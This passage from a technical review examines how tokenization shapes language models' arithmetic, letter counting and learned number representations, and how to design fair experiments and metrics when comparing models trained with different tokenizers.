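However, this is probably not the same fault as in GPT-3.5. When two numbers have the same length, their groups always line up, and the chance that their sum gains a digit is about the same at every length. Errors caused only by the extra digit would therefore not rise and fall every three digits. Bie and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mixture of tokens with different numbers of digits.

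The type of error also matches how the models tokenize numbers. Many wrong answers began with the same digits as the sum you get by shifting one number sideways. For 555555 + 123456, an answer starting with 567900 would count, because 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens, usually shifted by one. But the single-digit models made more of these errors in total, so longer tokens might help a model keep numbers aligned overall, even if a short token at the end does some harm. Comparing different companies' models can't settle this, because they differ in much more than their tokenizers.

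Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, also studied commas and other separators. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems with numbers of up to eight digits. In line with the earlier work, some of these models did at least as well with standard commas as with plain digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly with every kind of separator. It tokenizes each digit separately, so commas could not have changed how its digits were grouped.

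The less common formats show how much familiarity matters. Writing 922 436.38 with a thin space instead of a comma keeps the same groups of digits, but in a statistical model fitted to all the results, this change cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.7. The separator made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 in Singh and Strouse's test, but the model was given eight solved examples in the same format each time. Reddy and colleagues found that just two examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60% when the answer had to follow the unusual format, so examples apparently make up for much of the lack of familiarity.

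Digit grouping thus still had some effect on the leading models of 2025, but on longer numbers than before, and mainly when the models had to answer without tools. Newer models have since replaced them.

### Letter counting in 2025 and 2026

The best-known test of this kind, counting the r's in "strawberry", is no longer useful. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models answer it correctly, and there are signs that developers trained them on that question. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still got slight variations wrong, including one that misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. These few examples were picked to show failures, so they don't indicate how often such errors occur.

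Small open models from 2024 are much worse at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, which scored close to the 33% expected from random answers. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same number, usually 1, for nearly every word.

More recent open models do considerably better. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on tasks such as counting all the characters in a word. With four solved examples, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters reached 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% accuracy on this task. But no model scored above 6.75% at copying out the characters between two given positions in a document of several hundred words.

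Larni and colleagues attribute many of the counting errors to tokenization. Without written reasoning or solved examples, accuracy was 97.7% on English words that were a single token and 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it was 100% and 75%. If merging letters were the whole problem, one would expect accuracy to be lowest on single-token words, because their letters are the most completely hidden. Words with more tokens are also longer, which makes their letters harder to count regardless of tokenization.

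Their comparison with random strings is more informative because the strings were as long as the English words, but tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. If merging characters into larger tokens does harm, random strings should be easier despite being unfamiliar. Across all the tasks and models, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. The direction of these differences supports the tokenization account, but most comparisons showed no significant difference.

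In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted the items in lists of random strings more accurately than those in the comparison lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, according to the paper, but the result still shows that more tokens do not always make counting harder.

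### Why a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when its input is split into single characters. Characters may be a poor unit for the task, but the model was also trained almost entirely on the canonical segmentation. We can't tell from this test whether a model trained on characters from the start would score, say, 90% or 50%. A little extra training on varied segmentations reduces these drops in accuracy, which suggests that lack of training on other segmentations causes at least part of them.

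Robustness to segmentation changes at test time is poor evidence that the tokenizer had no influence on learning. A model that keeps 93% of its score under random splits can process other segmentations of a text, but it may still have learned different things from its training data than it would have with another tokenizer.

Gains in accuracy are more informative than drops, because lack of practice with a new grouping should lower accuracy. When Llama 3.1 nearly doubles its score with right-to-left groups, those groups must therefore suit its way of adding numbers. It had some indirect practice with them, though, because ordinary text contains many numbers with commas. The gain also applies only to a model that has already learned from left-to-right groups. With a different grouping in training, it might have learned another method of addition, and with more training it might have learned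 to deal with the extra digit. To find out, researchers have to train models with each grouping, either small ones on addition alone or larger ones on general text.

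## Small models trained on arithmetic, and what forms inside them

Models that learn only addition can be tiny, so researchers can train hundreds of them with numbers split into tokens in different ways. For *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained 720 such models to find out whether number tokenization matters because of its effect on the model's input or on its output. Ordinary language models use the same tokenizer for both, so tests on finished models cannot easily separate the two effects.

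Each model was a four-layer transformer with about 3.4 million parameters that learned to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999. The models read a number such as 347 either as a single token or as three digits, and wrote the answer either as a single token or digit by digit, which gave four conditions. All four shared the same architecture, problems and vocabulary, which had a token for every number from 0 to 999, so any consistent difference between them must come from how the numbers were split into tokens.

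In the main experiment, all numbers were written backwards, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) explains that this makes addition easier because, with the units first, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in that position and a carry the model has already worked out. In the normal order, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. In 347 + 253, the hundreds add up to 5, but a carry from the units passes through the tens and makes the answer 600.

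### One choice among 1,000, or three choices among 10

In training, a language model predicts a token, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct one. That loss determines how the model's parameters change. A model that writes whole numbers has to get from "347 + 231 =" to 578 in one step, with 1,000 possible answers and a single loss. A model that writes digits, units first, goes through three steps:

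1. It adds 7 and 1 and predicts 8, with a loss for that digit.
2. With the 8 already written, it adds 4 and 3 and predicts 7, with another loss.
3. With 8 and 7 written, it adds 3 and 2 and predicts 5, with a third loss.

A random guess is equally likely to be right whether the model picks one token from 1,000 or three digits from ten options each, because both give 1,000 possible answers. But the model that writes digits gets separate feedback on each one. Baeumel and colleagues call this view of tokenization "output supervision", because the output tokens determine what the model has to work out at each step.

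A single loss can give partial credit for correct digits, although they argue that it gives none. Suppose a model that writes the whole answer as one token has learned only that the answer ends in 8, and it divides its probability equally among the 100 numbers that do. Its loss falls from 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to 4.6 (the logarithm of 100). A model that writes one digit at a time and knows just as much has the same total loss. But this partial knowledge is harder to learn with whole-number tokens. The digit-writing model has one token for 8, while the other model has 100 unrelated tokens for numbers ending in 8 and must learn from examples what they have in common. It must also compute the whole answer in one step.

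The number of possible outputs probably doesn't cause the difficulty by itself. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), a small byte-level model had a loss of about 2.26 with either 256 or 4,096 possible outputs, when the added outputs were never correct. The addition models that wrote digits also had the full vocabulary to choose from, although they needed only ten of its tokens.

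### How much depends on the output

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how models write numbers. In their training curves, models that wrote numbers digit by digit learned quickly and reliably however they read them, while models that wrote numbers whole learned less reliably and ended up less accurate.

The pattern is less clear among the best models in each condition. The table shows their average accuracy on new problems, including results from a second experiment with digits in the normal order.

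| Numbers read as | Answer written as | Reversed digits | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

With reversed digits, the two mixed conditions did almost equally well, so these figures don't show that the output is more to blame than the input. Only the models that both read and wrote whole numbers did clearly worse. The training curves do differ by output, but they all come from one combination of training settings, and the best models in both mixed conditions used other combinations.

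The normal-order results support the conclusion better, since every selected model that wrote digits got everything right. But each average covers only four or five models and varies by chance. Reversing the digits only renames the tokens for models that read and write whole numbers, yet their average differs by almost five points between the two experiments.

Larger models also do better with single digits. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models with 0.9 billion parameters from scratch on addition and multiplication, using tokens of up to one, two or three digits. Single digits gave the highest accuracy, with a large lead on numbers longer than those in training. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) found that training was also more data-efficient with single digits. Both papers changed the tokenization of the input and output together, so they cannot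 show which change was responsible.

### Which digits a model works out in advance

If the loss at each step rewards only predicting the next token, training does not directly push a model that writes numbers one digit at a time to work out later digits early. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal values. They applied the probes at the equals sign, just before the model began its answer.

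In models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, as expected, since the model was about to write them all. They read the units digit less well when the model also read whole numbers. In models that wrote one digit at a time in reverse order, the probes could read the first digit of the answer but did little better than chance (10%) on the others. They did better with digits in the normal order, where the model has to anticipate carries.

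| Digit-writing models that read | Order | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Reversed | 11% | 10% |
| Digits | Normal | 29% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Reversed | 12% | 18% |
| Whole numbers | Normal | 69% | 56% |

The models therefore computed later digits when they needed them for the current one, even though the loss at that point did not reward this. Reversing the digits removes the need to look ahead, so it shows the mechanism most clearly, but language models normally write numbers with the most significant digit first.

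In the normal order, the input made a large difference too. The probes identified the second digit correctly 69% of the time when the model read whole numbers and 29% when it read digits. A probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the models that read digits may have computed more than the probes found. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the input hardly matters. Input units can also matter outside arithmetic. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025), enlarging only the input vocabulary consistently improved models trained on an artificial grammar.

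### Separate digits inside pretrained models

Large pretrained models show a similar pattern. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B, which have a single token for each number up to 999. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one position, such as the 7 and 1 in 347 + 231, and found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds.

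To check whether the models used these groups, the researchers replaced one group's activity during a sum with its activity from a different sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, copying its activity from the second sum into the first should produce 573. In Llama 3 8B, such changes produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter version. Copying a units digit that should have caused a carry usually changed the units but not the tens, so carries seem to depend on other parts of the model.

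The results differed for Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. Before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that faded in the last layers, and none for the units. This is what we would expect from output supervision, because the model writes the hundreds digit first and that digit depends on any carry from the tens. But Gemma differs from the other models in more than its tokenizer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

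### A detail that most papers leave out

If models with different number tokens have learned different tasks, comparing their arithmetic scores measures more than their ability to reason. Baeumel and colleagues checked how often researchers took this into account in 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested tokenized numbers. Another 83 (69%) did not mention that they were comparing models that use single-digit tokens with models that use longer number tokens.

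The survey doesn't show that any of these papers reached a wrong conclusion. The effect may be negligible in many of the comparisons, especially where models write out their working. But readers can't judge this unless the papers report each model's tokenization.

### One token per number, with many losses

Models that write numbers one digit at a time get more feedback and more steps in which to compute than models that write each number all at once. The two-by-two experiment cannot show which of these helps. Number-specific encodings offer some evidence, because they give every number a single token and supply its value separately. xVal multiplies a learned vector by the number. FoNE represents the number with waves of different lengths and predicts all the answer's digits at once.

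*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third version, BitTokens, which gives the model the 64 bits a computer would use to store the number. The model predicts all the bits of an answer in one step, with a separate loss for each bit.

The researchers trained models with 117 million parameters on a mixture of number tasks and web text. On multiplication, the share of exactly correct answers was 29.0% with tokens of up to three digits, 78.4% with single digits and 97.8% with BitTokens. A model can therefore do very well in a single step if the answer consists of parts with separate losses. Separate parts are not enough, though, since FoNE also uses them and reached only 16.4%. Binary numbers may be easier to multiply, and a base-10 version of the encoding did much worse. Without a training schedule that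 started with easy problems, BitTokens did worse at multiplication than single digits.

Extra steps seem to help with longer calculations. Among models trained only to find the mean of a list of numbers, those with ordinary digit tokens got far more of the leading digits right than those with BitTokens. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the chance to refine an answer over several steps.

### When models learn that numbers repeat

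The tokenizer can also affect how a model represents numbers. A number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, and its remainder after division by 2 shows whether it is even. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could predict such remainders from the learned values for each number token. They scored the classifier on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

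Checking whether a classifier can read a number's remainders from a model is a stricter test than looking for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Every language model examined had such patterns, and so did a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, had a stronger repeating pattern than a transformer, but the classifier could not read the remainders from the LSTM.

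Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so took several tokens, the classifier was nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token, its accuracy stayed near chance, and whether a model learned to add unfamiliar pairs at all depended on its random starting parameters and the optimizer.

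They again explain this by what each output token requires. In 123456 + 234789 = 358245, the last groups add up to 1245. The model has to write 245 and carry the 1, which means finding the remainder after division by 1,000. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are useful parts of the calculation. This holds only if the groups match place value. With one token per number and no sum above 999, the model never has to take a remainder. The number system matters too, since models trained on base-15 addition learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

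The nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in more than tokenization, because the three-digit task has only about 500,000 possible problems and the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times. Fu and colleagues therefore trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Remainders were readable with tokens of up to three digits but not with tokens of up to six. This is a fairer test, although giving every six-digit number its own token requires a vocabulary of about a million, so the model sees each token much less often.

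A model can learn from ordinary text what it fails to learn from single-token addition. Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with a tokenizer that has one token for each number up to 999. The classifier scored 96 for remainders after division by 2, and 85 for division by 10. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from other texts, the score for 10 fell to 29, which means that much of the information came from the words around each number. Pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters scored almost 100 for 2, 5 and 10.

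An effect found in models trained only on arithmetic may shrink or disappear in a broad training mixture, where sums are rare and numbers appear in many other contexts. Baeumel and colleagues argue that output supervision applies at any scale, because language models always learn from a loss on each token, but they cannot predict how large its effect would be. The results from web text do not settle this either, because those models all used the same tokenizer and readable remainders do not guarantee correct sums.

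## Matching text, compute and model size when the tokenizer changes

Researchers who train general-purpose models with different tokenizers can't keep everything else the same, because the amount of text in a training run depends on the tokenizer:

text = number of tokens × average bytes per token

If two tokenizers have different compression rates (average bytes per token), the models can be trained on the same number of tokens or the same amount of text, but not both. The tokenizer also affects model size, compute per token and how much text fits in the context window. Researchers must choose which of these to hold equal, and their choice can change the result.

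### Equal tokens or equal text

Suppose tokenizer A averages 3.0 bytes per token and tokenizer B averages 4.5. Training on 100 billion tokens then means training on 300 GB of text with tokenizer A and 450 GB with tokenizer B. If both models train on 300 GB instead, the model with tokenizer B trains on only 66.7 billion tokens, a third fewer. It also gets a third fewer parameter updates, because there is one update per batch of tokens. With about a million tokens per batch, it gets about 64,000 updates and the other model gets about 95,000.

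Real tokenizers can differ much more than this. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with a different tokenizer, on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The table shows how much text five of the models were trained on, and how much text fits on average into their context window of 4,096 tokens.

| Tokenizer | Text in 100 billion tokens | Text in one context window |
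|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 100 GB | 4 KB |
| GPT-2 | 264 GB | 11 KB |
| Comma | 279 GB | 11 KB |
| Llama 3.2 | 452 GB | 19 KB |
| Gemma 2 | 471 GB | 19 KB |

The byte-level model would need about 471 billion tokens to cover as much text as the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. As a check, the researchers retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text, which took 162,000 updates with Comma's tokenizer and 100,000 with Llama's.

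Putting the same amount of text into every batch would match both the text and the number of updates. Each batch for tokenizer B would then contain a third fewer tokens, so the model would still make a third fewer predictions overall, and each update would be based on fewer predictions.

When text is limited, models trained on the same number of tokens can also differ in how often they see the same text. The models in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* each trained on 9.2 billion tokens from a 25 GB collection, making between 2.0 and 2.9 passes through it. If a tokenizer packs more text into each token, the extra text the model sees is mostly repeated, and is probably less useful than new text.

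Models given the same documents in the same order can still train on different text if their tokenizers differ. Training software packs documents into sequences of a fixed number of tokens, and the software in that study cut off whatever did not fit, discarding between 30% and 44% of the text depending on the tokenizer. The runs' settings can look identical, so researchers may miss the difference unless they record the text that remains after packing.

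### Model size and computation

The learned values that a model looks up for its tokens form a table, with one row per token and a row length equal to the model's width. Many models have a second table of the same size at the output, which they use to give every token in the vocabulary a score. At a width of 2,048, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens therefore adds

2 × 224,000 × 2,048 ≈ 0.92 billion parameters

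In a small model this is a large share of the total. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) calculated that the 14 models above have from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, although the network between the tables is the same size in all of them.

The two tables affect computation differently. At the input, the model only looks up one row per token, which costs almost nothing however long the table is. At the output, it multiplies its internal values by the whole table to score every possible next token. With a network of 1.3 billion parameters between the tables, a vocabulary of 256,000 makes each token about 34% more expensive than a vocabulary of 32,000. (This leaves out the cost of relating each token to earlier ones, which depends on the context length.)

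If tokenizer A has a smaller vocabulary than tokenizer B, there are three ways to match the runs. In each, the model with tokenizer A trains on 100 billion tokens, or 300 GB.

| Held equal | Tokens for B | Text for B | Computation for B, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 billion | 450 GB | 134% |
| Text | 66.7 billion | 300 GB | 89% |
| Computation | 74.9 billion | 337 GB | 100% |

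At this size, matching computation gives nearly the same result as matching text. In larger models it is closer to matching tokens, because the network grows faster than the output table. With a 70-billion-parameter network and a width of 8,192, the larger vocabulary adds only about 3% to the computation per token. The compute-matched run for tokenizer B would then use 97 billion tokens, or 439 GB of text. A compute-matched comparison can therefore test something rather different in small models than in large ones.

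Matching the total number of parameters would make the comparison worse. The model with the small vocabulary has about 1.43 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are in the network between the tables. With the large vocabulary, the tables take 1.05 billion, which would leave only 0.38 billion for the network. Table and network parameters also aren't interchangeable, because a row in the input table is active only when its token occurs, while the model uses the whole network for every token.

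The simplest solution is to give all the tokenizers the same vocabulary size. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* kept nearly all of its vocabularies at about 128,000 tokens, so its models have almost exactly the same number of parameters. Matching vocabulary sizes matters a great deal at that scale because tables that grow with the vocabulary hold 591 million of the models' 1.27 billion parameters. However, such a study can't show the effect of vocabulary size.

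Lopardo and colleagues studied vocabulary size by training models in five languages with vocabularies of 8,192 to 114,688 tokens, keeping the amount of text fixed within each language. They describe the design as controlling for compute and model capacity, but it does so only for the network between the input and output embedding tables. The largest vocabulary needs tables with 14 times as many rows as the smallest, and models with smaller vocabularies process more tokens to get through the same text.

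Developers often set the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, which can make the length of training depend on vocabulary size without anyone noticing. The 1.27-billion-parameter models trained on 10.5 tokens for each parameter in the network and the output table. Their vocabularies were so similar in size that the rule changed the length of training by less than 1%. But a model of the same width with a vocabulary of 256,000 would train on 11.3 billion tokens under this rule, 47% more than the 7.7 billion for one with a vocabulary of 32,000.

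### Context, learning rate and starting values

A context window of 4,096 tokens holds about 12 KB of text with tokenizer A and 18 KB with tokenizer B, both in training and in tests with long inputs. Lengthening the window for tokenizer A would equalize the amount of text but increase the compute needed per token. The difference hardly matters for short test questions, because they fit in either window.

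The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Altıntaş and colleagues used the same peak rate of 0.001 for all 14 models. This is a natural choice in a controlled comparison, but it may not be fair. A large vocabulary contains many rare tokens whose input embeddings seldom receive a useful training signal, so a model that uses one may need a different rate. If researchers tune the rate with one tokenizer and reuse it for the others, the first tokenizer may have an advantage. They can check this with little compute by trying several rates for every tokenizer in a small model.

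The learning rate also falls towards the end of a run, which usually improves the model noticeably. A fair comparison at 300 GB of text therefore needs both models to finish their schedules at 300 GB. If the model with tokenizer B were instead saved at 300 GB during its 450 GB run, its learning rate would still be fairly high, while the other model would have completed its schedule. If the schedule keeps the rate constant for most of the run, researchers can branch off a copy before the 300 GB point and lower the rate only in the copy, which takes far less compute than starting again.

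Models also start with random parameters, and some starting values turn out better than others. To reduce this source of chance, Altıntaş and colleagues merged all 14 vocabularies into one list and drew one set of starting values for each entry. A token such as "the" therefore started with the same values in every model that had it. The network between the input and output tables also started with the same values in every model. Chance still plays a role, because the models receive different tokens from the first batch onwards and a different draw might have suited another tokenizer better.

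Repeating runs with different random starting values, or seeds, shows how much chance affects the results. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* did this for five tokenizers. Its main score, the average bits per byte over 31 languages, had a standard deviation of 0.0012 between seeds. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single run, so the researchers counted a difference as larger than chance only if it was at least 2√2 single-run standard deviations, or about 0.0034 bits per byte.

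### Languages and subjects

Developers often set the share of each language and subject in the training text by token count. Altıntaş and colleagues trained their models on 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion tokens of each of the other languages. The amount of text in those tokens depends on the tokenizer. In a sample of translated sentences, a Farsi word took an average of 4.43 tokens with Comma's tokenizer and 1.83 with Gemma 2's. At those rates, 15 billion tokens contain about 3.4 billion Farsi words with Comma's tokenizer and 8.2 billion with Gemma 2's. The difference in English is proportionally much smaller, at 28 and 35 billion words. For every 100 English words, the model using Comma's tokenizer would train on 12 Farsi words and the model using Gemma 2's on 23. If the Gemma 2 tokenizer's model then did better in Farsi, the larger share of Farsi text could be the reason.

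If each language's share of the training data is set by amount of text, the number of tokens in each language can differ between tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice* includes an experiment that shows how much this can matter. The researchers built a tokenizer with far more vocabulary for Tamil, which cut the number of tokens per Tamil word by 62%. A model trained with it on the same total amount of text as a reference model predicted Tamil worse, by 0.267 bits per byte. One possible reason was that it had trained on fewer Tamil tokens. When the researchers adjusted the mixture so that both models had the same number of tokens in each language, the gap fell to 0.181, so the number of tokens accounted for about a third of it.

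The same problem arises across subjects. Computer code contains long runs of spaces and mathematics contains many digits, so tokenizers that split ordinary prose similarly can differ a lot on both. Training two models on the same number of code tokens could therefore give one much more code than the other, and any comparison of their programming ability would partly reflect that difference.

### Is the extra text part of the tokenizer's effect?

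Singh and Strouse saw the extra text as an obstacle to a fair comparison. They suspected that OpenAI chose tokens of up to three digits partly because the same number of tokens then contains more numerical data.

Altıntaş and colleagues defend matching models by number of training tokens because developers usually plan and report training in tokens and choose tokenizers partly for their compression. They also argue that training length strongly affects performance, so training on equal text would leave some models undertrained or overtrained. This argument assumes that tokens are the right measure of training length. Measured in text, their byte-level model had only about a fifth as much training as the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, so matching tokens doesn't avoid the problem.

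*Tokenizer ablations* (Meister, 2026), which accompanies a collection of 220 models trained from scratch with 94 tokenizers, takes a stronger position. It describes the differences in token counts, packing and text per context window as "the effect under study, not a confound to remove". Yet *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice*, which has the same lead author and draws on the same collection, treats the amount of text as a possible confounder and estimates its influence. In runs that differed only in the amount of training text, the score improved by 0.019 to 0.040 bits per byte for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of that amount.

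At that rate, training tokenizer B's model on 50% more text would make a difference of about 0.008 to 0.016 bits per byte. This is at least twice the threshold for chance and larger than many of the differences the study found between tokenizers, the largest of which was 0.039. When the researchers retrained selected pairs with equal text, one of their 25 comparisons reversed. So the amount of text rarely changed which tokenizer did better in that study, but it could account for much of a small difference.

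The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "confounder", which is something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If richer companies chose larger vocabularies and also trained their models for longer, wealth would be a confounder in a comparison of those models. In a token-matched experiment, the extra text is a result of the tokenizer and a link between it and the outcome, which statisticians call a mediator. Whether to hold a mediator constant depends on the question being asked.

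The total effect of a tokenizer is the difference it makes within a fixed budget when everything that depends on the tokenizer is free to change. The direct effect is the part that remains when researchers hold a mediator constant, here the amount of text. In an invented but realistic example, a model with tokenizer A scores 0.800 bits per byte (lower is better) after 300 GB of text. The model with tokenizer B scores 0.790 after the same number of tokens (450 GB), but 0.802 after the same 300 GB. Switching to tokenizer B improves the score by 0.010 in total, but its direct effect is to worsen the score by 0.002. The extra text accounts for the 0.012 difference. Tokenizer B is therefore the better choice for a developer with a fixed token budget, even though its way of splitting text is slightly worse for learning.

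| Held equal | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Total effect for a developer with a fixed number of training tokens |
| Computation | Total effect for a developer with a fixed amount of computing |
| Text | Direct effect, apart from the amount of text |

Computation is usually what costs money, so the compute-matched comparison is the most useful for choosing a tokenizer. But if a developer has already used all the available text, more compression can't provide more text, so the text-matched comparison gives the total effect.

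Equal text is the right starting point for questions about inductive bias, because inductive bias concerns what different learners conclude from the same data. But even when text is matched, changing the tokenizer changes more than the token boundaries. A model that reads and writes single digits also gets more steps of computation per number and more separate losses, which may be why it learns arithmetic differently. Researchers would have to hold those constant as well to isolate the effect of the boundaries. That effect may also change with the amount of text, and a single text-matched comparison can't rule out that a tokenizer that helps at 300 GB makes no difference at 3,000 GB.

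### A protocol for testing digit grouping

Academic groups can now run the experiment that Singh and Strouse proposed at a modest scale. Altıntaş and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, trained each of their models in three to five days on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The following design would test whether digit grouping creates a lasting bias, and it avoids most of the matching problems.

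Three groups of models would differ only in how the tokenizer splits numbers: left-to-right in threes, right-to-left in threes, or into single digits. All would use the same vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. To build it, researchers would run BPE on text without digits and then add all 1,110 strings of one, two or three digits. The single-digit models would never use 1,100 of these entries, which is less than 1% of the vocabulary. But sharing the vocabulary would give all the models embedding tables of the same size, which could start with identical values, and the tokenizers would split all text other than numbers the same way.

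Grouping digits in threes gives the same number of tokens whether the grouping starts from the left or the right. An eight-digit number, for example, takes three tokens either way. Runs that differ only in this direction and use the same documents therefore match in tokens, text, computation, context and packing, so there is no need to choose which of these to match. Any difference beyond chance must come from where the boundaries fall. *Tokenizer ablations* includes tokenizers that come close to this pair, with rules that differ only in the direction of digit grouping. But their vocabularies were learned separately, so some of their other tokens may differ too.

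Single-digit tokenization needs a matching rule. If digits made up 5% of the text and the rest averaged 4.5 bytes per token, splitting numbers into single digits would raise the total number of tokens by up to 15%. The single-digit models would therefore need two versions, one trained on the same text as the other models and one trained on the same number of tokens. Because the vocabulary is the same size, the second version would also closely match the other models in computation. An advantage in both versions would be strong evidence for single-digit tokenization, since the second version is trained on less text. If the advantage appeared only with equal text, it could come from the additional tokens and computation.

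**Model sizes and training lengths.** Altıntaş and colleagues left harder mathematics out of their tests because models of this size performed inconsistently on it. A comparison is useless if all the models score close to zero, so the training text should contain a lot of mathematics. *Tokenizer ablations* is a suitable starting point. Its 69 models have 1.27 billion parameters each and were trained on 20 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics and code. The plan below varies model size and training length separately so that researchers can tell their effects apart.

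| Parameters | Training tokens | Seeds per arm | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 20 billion | 5 | All |
| 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 5 | All |
| 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 3 | All |
| 7 billion | 100 billion | 3 | The two groupings in threes |

With two versions of the single-digit arm, the total is 58 runs. The token count is for runs with digits grouped in threes, and the text-matched single-digit runs would use somewhat more tokens.

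Each seed should set both the initial weights and the document order, and all arms should use the same seeds. Averaging over five seeds reduces chance variation in the difference between two arms by more than half compared with single runs. Three seeds reduce it by about 40%. The learning rate should come from a small trial with the same number of attempts for every arm.

The main test would be 4,000 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, written without commas and answered without intermediate steps. In half of them, the answer would be longer than both addends, the case in which GPT-3.5 usually failed. A second test would use word problems, with the intermediate steps written out. As a check, researchers would measure bits per byte on text without numbers, where the experiment's arms should hardly differ.

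**Prediction.** Researchers should write down what they expect before training starts, including what would count against it. There is a precedent in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice*. Before testing whether repeated training text had caused the poor results in Tamil, the researchers decided to count its influence as material if the loss without repetition fell below 70% of the original loss. It fell to 52%. For digit grouping, suitable predictions would be:

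- On sums whose answer is longer than both addends, the left-to-right models will be at least 10 percentage points less accurate than the right-to-left models, and most of the additional errors will start at the fourth digit.
- On the other sums, the two will be within 3 points of each other.
- If the effect persists with scale, the gap in the 7-billion-parameter models will be at least half as large as in the 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same number of training tokens.
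- If it persists with longer training, the gap at 100 billion tokens will be at least half of the gap at 20 billion.
- On word problems with written working, the gap will be under 3 points, because a model can regroup the digits as it writes.

A gap of less than 3 points on the first kind of sum at every size would count against the prediction, provided the models can do the task at all and don't get nearly everything right. Researchers should choose the length of the numbers using only the right-to-left models' scores on a trial seed, then leave that seed out of the analysis, so that they don't pick a test that favours the expected result.

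## Measuring models that use different tokens

Training software reports a language model's loss as an average over tokens, so the losses of two models with different tokenizers are in different units. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.6 nats per token and model B has 2.9. (A nat is the unit of loss used with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) If A's tokens average 4.0 bytes and B's average 4.75, then on 1,000 bytes of text A has a total loss of 650 nats over 250 tokens, and B has a total loss of 611 nats over 211 tokens. B gives the text a higher probability, and its loss per token is higher only because each of its tokens covers more text.

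Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text:

bits per byte = loss per token in nats / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Model A scores 2.6 / (0.693 × 4.0) ≈ 0.94 and model B scores 2.9 / (0.693 × 4.75) ≈ 0.88. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits.

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text, recommends giving all models the same vocabulary where possible and using bits per byte otherwise. Researchers who compare tokenizers cannot give every model the same vocabulary, so they need a measure such as bits per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also lists loss per word, but it splits words at spaces, so it does not suit languages written without spaces, such as Chinese.

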